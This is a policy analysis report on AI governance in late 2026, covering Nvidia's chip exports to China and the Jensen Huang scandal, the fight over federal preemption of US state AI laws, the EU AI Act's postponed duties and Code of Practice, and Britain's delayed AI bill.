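None of the approved chips had shipped by May, partly because China had to allow them in, and the first H200s arrived only in the summer. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. The US government's share would be about $600 million, which gives it a financial reason to approve sales that it is also responsible for licensing.

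Huang's deliberate effort and the resulting change in policy are better documented than any company's influence on the California bills. To call this regulatory capture, one would also have to show that the change went against the public interest, which is harder. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, at first defended the decision as part of a strategy for American dominance, and the department refused or left unapproved most of what the companies asked for. But approving chips for a company already on a Pentagon list is difficult to reconcile with the purpose of the controls. Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), citing Reuters, also reported that Nvidia consulted two of the Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, about the proposed licensing requirements, though nobody has established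 whether their advice changed anything.

### The scandal of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. They report that Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

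In early December, House committee leaders questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public. Mast complained that the answers he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports his replies to the senators. These were the main disputes after the Senate hearing.

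| Matter | On record | Alleged | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Huang believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China | Mast accuses him of "willful blindness" | Huang says Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them |
| Alice Huang | Jensen Huang admits the affair | US officials say she had ties to Chinese intelligence | China denies it; he does not believe he gave her sensitive information |
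| Megaspeed | The Commerce Department restricted exports to it on 23 November | The New York Times reported that Commerce handed its smuggling investigation to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers made contact | Commerce says it followed proper procedure |
| Licences | The department approved chips for Tencent, by then on the Pentagon's list | A former White House official doubts that it seriously reviewed the security risks | Nvidia says the process took over half a year and imposed strict conditions |
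| Trump's intervention | Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang and called Huang twice | Senators questioned his motives | Huang does not believe Trump expected anything in return |

The affair does not show whether the H200 decision was sound, and no evidence in the table shows that Alice Huang influenced it. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. The investigation does not establish that they did, and Lutnick had not yet testified when Huang did.

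### The reversal

The Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. Officials had probably begun drafting the changes before the resignation, since four days is very little time to write them. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the new rule limits this. It also requires a licence when a foreign factory makes advanced chips for a Chinese designer. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

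Congress then returned to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three measures to it, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200, and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. When Eastland wrote, Congress had not yet passed the bill, and negotiators were expected to publish the final text within days.

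Support for these measures predated the scandal. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to the H200 decision, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 the following month, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. In April the committee approved more export-control bills with support from both parties, but none had become law by November.

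Comparing the two defence bills gives some idea of the scandal's effect. In both years Nvidia opposed limits on its sales to China, and the limits had supporters in both parties. Nvidia spent $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, slightly above its quarterly average for 2025. Congressional leaders dropped the provision in 2025, but in 2026 leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

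Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, and the 2026 bill bans the sale of Blackwells, which Trump says he does not want to allow. The White House may therefore have had less reason to fight it than to fight the Gain AI Act. The scandal probably determined the timing of the measures and may have determined whether they survived.

Attention also changed what Nvidia said it could do to track its chips. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies abroad that specialise in AI to use its software, which can report where its processors are. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the Gain AI Act, asked Huang why the company had spent $5 million fighting a bill he now seemed to favour. Huang said he did not know the bill's details. Banks probably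 overstated what Nvidia spent on his bill, since $5 million matches its total spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

### When money works

Nvidia succeeded in 2025 because it had to persuade only a few people. The president could permit the sales, and a handful of congressional leaders could leave one provision out of a very long bill. Most voters had little reason to follow either decision. Nvidia's access to Trump probably mattered more than its lobbying budget, which would explain how it succeeded while spending so little on lobbying.

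Spending on elections was a worse investment. Rival donors countered Leading the Future's spending. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which made a candidate's links to the industry a possible weakness. The spending could still benefit the industry, most likely by helping a bill fail quietly in a future Senate.

Public attention defeated Nvidia under unusually favourable conditions. The bills were already drafted, and lawmakers from both parties supported them because they feared China. Frontier AI safety has no comparable agreement behind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this distinction at the hearing, saying that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had met nobody who wanted China's military to use American AI. Voters' anger about data centres and jobs may not lead them to support safety testing either.

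Even at the height of the scandal, one provision changed in the industry's favor. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the latest version lets them do so with US permission. The main measure may also be temporary. Lau and colleagues described the revised AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban, but Eastland wrote a few days later that it would last at least 18 months. If Eastland is right, chipmakers could ask again for permission to make the sales once the ban expires, when fewer people may be paying attention.

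## The fight over replacing US state AI laws with one national rule

The federal government controls chip exports, but most American rules for AI itself come from the states because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Since 2025 the White House and many Republicans in Congress have tried to override the state rules. Lawyers call it preemption when a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Whether preemption would make AI more dangerous depends on how much safety the state laws provide together and what Congress would replace them with.

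### How a patchwork affects safety

Differing state laws can weaken safety if companies face conflicting duties, if they move to the state with the most lenient rules (regulatory arbitrage), or if each state relies on another to regulate.

The clearest conflict comes from online safety. In a debate covered by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers pointed out that some laws make services verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that could prove them. Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the trade groups that fought SB 53 in California. The frontier AI laws haven't produced a conflict like this. For example, a company that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents usually meets California's too.

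Schruers also warned that services may leave states where compliance is too hard. But a frontier developer would gain little by moving its offices, because a state can regulate companies based elsewhere. To avoid a state's law, it would probably have to stop serving the state's residents, and about a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier safety laws. Even so, fear of losing companies can influence a governor, and may have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

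It is harder to tell whether states are waiting for one another. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, which suggests they aren't. Only three states have frontier safety laws, but the others may see no point in making developers publish documents that California law already makes public.

A patchwork of state laws can also strengthen safety. If a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to vary its product, those rules become the standard in other markets too. Legislators can spread a standard by copying it. The transparency rules in the New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical to those in California's SB 53, and a federal draft of June 2026 took some of its wording almost verbatim from that law, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

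This effect also spreads a law's weaknesses. Bullock observes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

The other advantage of a patchwork is that one veto cannot end regulation. Nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois later enacted an outside audit requirement of the kind California's legislators had cut from SB 53. Preemption could remove all three states' laws at once. If each state independently had a 20% chance of repealing its law, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. Adding a 10% chance that Congress overrides them all would raise that to 10.7%. A good federal law could compensate for the loss, but the first attempts at preemption offered no replacement.

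### Overriding the states without replacing their rules

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters put the moratorium into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the attempts that followed.

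That November, President Trump urged Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defence bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The attempt failed. Nvidia kept the Gain AI Act out of the same bill.

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy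 Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

The Federal Trade Commission made a related argument in July 2026, when it sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted wherever it conflicted with "a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced the act.

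### Utah and Colorado

The White House had more success directly pressuring state politicians. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former Google sales manager, wrote HB 286, a bill to regulate developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran large chatbots that minors could foreseeably use. They would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

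On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force. Its timing makes it likely that it influenced senators, but nobody has shown how many. The White House's opposition did not stop Republican voters from choosing Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, over a sitting state senator in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

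Colorado's case is more complicated because its law was already in trouble within the state. The 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters, and divided the duties between developers and the businesses that use their systems.

Both groups had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to document each system's limits and testing for their business customers, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, and alert the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. Businesses had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to tell people when AI was helping to make a decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer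 a chance to correct wrong data and appeal to a human.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act with reservations and said the federal government would be better placed to regulate. Legislators then postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May, before any court had ruled or the act had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement focused on notice to the public.

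EPIC said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments in the 2024 act best fit this description, and they could reveal a biased system before it harmed anyone. Notice helps people only after a business has decided to use AI on them, and they have to find the problem themselves.

The lawsuits probably hastened this change, but the erosion also had causes inside the state. The governor had doubts from the start, and legislators voted for the postponement in August 2025, before the federal task force existed. The new law also gave Colorado little protection from Washington, since Bullock concluded that the federal draft released three weeks later would almost certainly have voided it too.

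### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois went further than California. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, who must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But auditing frontier AI is so new that these phrases have little settled meaning, and the law gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. The audited company also pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and thinks only the uncertain prospect of later lawsuits would deter them from rubber-stamping. He thinks the law is well drafted but doubts that any state government can run such a technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

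In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. On 7 May it wrote to Governor Ned Lamont asking for a veto and warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado retreated from its own AI law one week after CCIA's letter. Similar industry objections therefore had opposite results in two states with Democratic governors. One difference is that Colorado was already defending its law in court.

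### From a freeze to a floor

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought serious federal rules into the debate on 4 June 2026 when they released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

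Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its preemption of state AI laws (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court.

They had good reason to worry, because the words "specifically regulating" have no history in preemption law. Bullock expected judges to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on the sale of meat because the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the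 model. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he judged it harmful overall, mainly because it would block the stronger state laws he expected from 2027 to 2029.

In July the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower preemption clause. Trahan outlined another version on 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms.

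| Version | State laws overridden | State laws left standing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | General laws and rules on the use of AI | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk | General laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protection of minors, and the state's own use of AI | No end date |
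| Trahan's outline, November | Only laws less protective than the federal one | As in July, plus more protective laws | No full text released |

The July bill was stronger than California's law in several respects. It would require the theft of a model's weights to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act provides.

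Most objections concerned timing and permanence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would fall immediately, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. ARI also objected that the preemption would never expire. Much would depend on one federal department, whereas three state governments can now enforce their own laws. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

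The clause is also ambiguous. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and "new" could mean obligations created after the act or any that go beyond it. On the first reading, existing state laws might survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests otherwise, because it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

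Trahan's November version would remove the threat to stricter state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

### One audit duty under a ceiling and under a floor

The July bill did not let states set stricter requirements than Congress in the areas it covered. The November version allows stricter state requirements but not weaker ones.

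Suppose a state requires every AI developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an outsider twice a year to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. One such developer has earned $2 billion over the past three years and spent $4 billion on AI development. Under the July bill, it would count as a "large" developer and need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. It would not need the twice-yearly assessments of whether its safeguards are adequate, because these apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

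Under the ceiling, the state's duty disappears. Instead of two examinations a year of whether its safeguards are adequate, the developer faces one of whether it does what it has promised. It can reduce that burden by promising less, as long as it still meets the federal minimum. Under a floor with the same federal duties, it must satisfy both governments. The two rules differ only where a state is stricter than Congress, so if another state requires an audit only every third year, the yearly federal audit applies under either rule.

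For the biggest developers, the federal assessments would be about as frequent as the state's, but they would start later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first verifier with capacity received its licence. Even if the department met its deadline and licensed a verifier the next day, a developer could wait about 18 months for its first federal assessment. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart begins.

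A federal floor is hard to apply because someone must decide which law is more protective. Illinois's audits might cover a developer that the federal assessments miss, but use auditors no agency has licensed, so a court could reasonably call either law stricter.

A third option would override state laws only where they conflict with the federal one. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that does this. The twice-yearly audit would still be required, because a company can carry it out and still obey federal law. Butler favours this approach as long as Congress first matches the strongest state protections.

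### Is one national rule worth the price?

In the industry's best-known estimate, from November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster AI adoption. CCIA itself chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity.

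Federal taxes bring in roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion of revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output, close to 1% of what the US economy is likely to produce over the decade. State AI laws would have to slow adoption a great deal to cost that much. The count of 131 enacted laws doesn't show that they do, because it doesn't measure how much each law requires.

The estimate also has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only duties concerning catastrophic risk. Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, but the main duties in California's frontier law apply only to large companies. His point is more plausible for laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which covered ordinary employers and lenders. The July bill would not have protected them from such laws, because it left states free to regulate businesses that use AI.

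At the December debate, Fiefia replied that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. This is only partly true of frontier safety, where three states have passed largely the same transparency rules and Illinois's audits are the main experiment. He argued more persuasively against the proposed freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he is closer to the July bill's sponsors than his opposition to broad preemption suggests.

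A better argument for a national rule is that the federal government can do things that states can't. Bullock stresses its experience in writing detailed regulations, and thinks it should begin building expertise before a crisis. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, the department was improvising with powers Congress had designed for other purposes. But Congress can give federal agencies a larger role without forbidding stricter state laws. Federal officials could license auditors and suspend dangerous models while Illinois kept its own audits.

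A federal floor cannot give companies uniform rules, so they have less reason to support Trahan's new version than the July bill. Trump, who would have to sign it, has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard that forbids conflicting state laws. At the December debate, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia had little confidence in a comprehensive one. Fiefia plans to bring HB 286 back in Utah's next session, this time as a state senator.

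## Postponed AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Colorado postponed its AI act and then replaced it before it ever applied. The European Union has kept its own AI Act, but in July 2026, six days before the largest set of duties was due to start, it gave companies another 16 months. In 2024, Britain's government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had still not introduced a bill by the start of December 2026. Delays like these are hard to judge because a government that can't yet enforce a rule has good reason to wait, and one that no longer wants the rule can give the same reason.

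### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Its longest list of duties applies to companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These companies must reduce risks, use high-quality data, keep logs and documentation, and allow for human oversight, according to EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). The European Commission's AI Office enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build.

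The amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the dates.

| Rules | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
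| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

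The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk. The delayed duties resemble those in Colorado's 2024 act more than those in California's SB 53. Job and loan applicants will wait longer for protection, but frontier developers got no extra time to prepare for oversight of their models.

### More than a change of dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The Act's duties are general, so an engineer told to make a system appropriately accurate needs standards to know which tests to run. A company that follows the official standards can also presume that it complies.

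The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Under its version, the high-risk duties would have started once standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, fixed the start at those dates instead. Companies now know when to be ready, but the duties can't start sooner even if the standards are finished early.

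The delay also has a permanent effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus moves the cut-off by 16 months and makes clear that the exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. A company could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and still be selling the same tool in 2032 without meeting any of the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Many software products will lose the exemption because their makers update them often, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.

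Other changes weaken or simplify duties:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must "take measures to support" such understanding and need not guarantee any level of it.
- A company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but without a summary of its reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.
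- The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write matching ones into the machinery law by August 2028.
- The Commission may switch off particular duties for products that other EU laws already protect equally well.

The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have removed companies' duties to train staff and to register systems they had judged exempt. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in weaker form. They also added the ban on sexual deepfakes after the chatbot Grok generated such images of real people on the social network X.

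The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. The office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms. It can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its capacity to use these powers is less certain. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The final law provides for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

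### Who wanted a delay

The Commission cited competitiveness as well as the missing standards. Its press release on the May 2026 deal between Parliament and the Council, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, placed the Omnibus in a programme "to boost Europe's competitiveness". The Commission's own figures give that argument little support. It expected the whole package to save between €297 million and €433 million, and the larger sum is about 0.002% of the EU's annual output. Clearer rules may have benefits that nobody has counted, but a saving this small can't do much to help European companies keep up with American ones.

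In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year suspension of both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The companies eventually got a delay of 16 months for hiring, lending and similar uses, 12 months for products, and none for general-purpose models.

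That is at most a partial success for the companies, and their letter may not have caused the delay. Standards bodies were already behind schedule, so the Commission would have faced the same problem without any lobbying. Showing that companies caused the delay would require evidence that the Commission would otherwise have kept the date, for example by issuing temporary guidance.

American pressure does little to explain which AI Act deadlines were postponed. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders against excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and platform laws he considered unfair to American companies. But the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, started on time. The postponed duties fall on a much wider range of companies, many of them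 European manufacturers, banks and employers. The pressure may have made the Commission more willing to loosen digital rules in general, but that effect would be hard to detect in any one provision.

The clearest loss was the AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful result. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

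Revised EU rules on defective products fill part of the gap. From December 2026 they cover software, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving fault. The rules don't cover being refused a job or a loan by a biased system. The high-risk duties won't protect rejected applicants until December 2027 at the earliest, although ordinary discrimination and data protection law still applies.

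### Was the delay necessary?

A postponement meant for preparation should cover only the rules that aren't ready and leave them as strong as they were, and someone should use the time to remove the obstacle. The high-risk delay is reasonably well limited to such rules, since the Omnibus left most of the others alone. It does worse at preserving their strength, because it exempts systems released in the meantime. The legislators wrote that they were easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection", but that can't be true of the 16 months in which the duties don't apply.

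There was a real case for waiting, because without standards a small company would have had to guess what the law required and risk a fine for guessing wrong. But the EU had already handled a similar problem with general-purpose models by requiring developers to comply from August 2025 and giving the Commission the power to fine them a year later. The same approach to high-risk systems would have made companies start documenting and testing, without exempting everything they sold in the meantime.

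The Commission did not compare these options or carry out an impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It called the amendments technical, but the date a rule takes effect determines who is protected and when.

The best evidence still to come on whether the delay is sequencing or erosion is how the extra time is used, and the early signs are mixed. Governments should have named their national authorities by 2 August 2025. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that in December 2026 Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. National governments therefore helped cause the delay and then voted for it in the Council. The Commission has written to them urging them to act. If the authorities and standards are in place by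 the autumn of 2027 and the duties begin on time, the delay will look like sequencing with an overgenerous exemption. If governments are still late and use their lateness to justify another postponement, it will be erosion.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are worded as broadly as those for high-risk systems, so the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that sets them out in detail. The experts included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI's dangers. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part. The experts released drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, missed a deadline in May, and published the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the rules began to apply.

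The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should write a safety framework, assess their models before release and report serious incidents. They should also use outside evaluators, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

The drafts became less demanding in some ways. The March 2025 draft dropped most of the performance indicators that outsiders could have used to judge whether a developer kept its promises. It also moved large-scale illegal discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

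Critics saw the change on discrimination as a concession to companies. It was defensible when the experts made it, because the high-risk duties were due to cover discrimination from August 2026. The Omnibus then postponed those duties, and nobody put discrimination back into the code. Each decision had a reason, but together they left a gap that neither would have left alone.

Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the original list of signatories.

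A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show that it complies in some other way, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The legislators explained that codes have limited legal effect. That is true of voluntary codes, but formal approval could have given them more.

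### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, the same day the new transparency rules took effect. The Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

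The ban on sexual deepfakes also took effect on time. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use a system in the EU that is made to produce them. A general image generator is also illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and its maker hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

On the first day the Commission sent questions about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It sent them under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, so they do not show how it will use its new powers over AI companies. It announced no fine that day, and could hardly have done so, because it must first give a company its preliminary findings and a chance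 to respond. Developers of general-purpose models have the same protection, so a fine against one of them within four months would have been very quick. If the AI Office formally demanded documents from Meta, the biggest developer to reject the code, that would be a better early sign that it is willing to use its powers.

UA.News reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible when the ban began. This shows how little a ban does before anyone enforces it. If the same sites were still accessible a year later, that would be evidence of decoupling.

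Missing guidance was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but it didn't delay the ban. The Commission has published only draft guidelines on how the ban works and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began. A ban on one kind of product is much simpler to follow than a long list of testing and record-keeping duties, which explains some of the difference. The rest is probably political, because the Grok scandal had angered the public and nobody campaigned openly for nudification apps.

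### Britain's missing bill

Britain had fewer AI rules to postpone than the EU. Since 2016 its governments had preferred to leave AI to existing regulators and to control its uses rather than the technology itself (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models".

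Labour originally planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models for testing by the AI Security Institute, which it had renamed from the AI Safety Institute. By June 2025 ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, published by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, which would also deal with copyright. That made a bill less likely, because musicians and AI companies were already fighting over copyright, and safety tests could have been required without settling their dispute. In March 2026 *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, criticised the government because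 20 months had produced "no bill, no consultation and very little comment".

Meanwhile, the institute tested models by voluntary agreement, with some success. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers. He added that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped giving enough protection.

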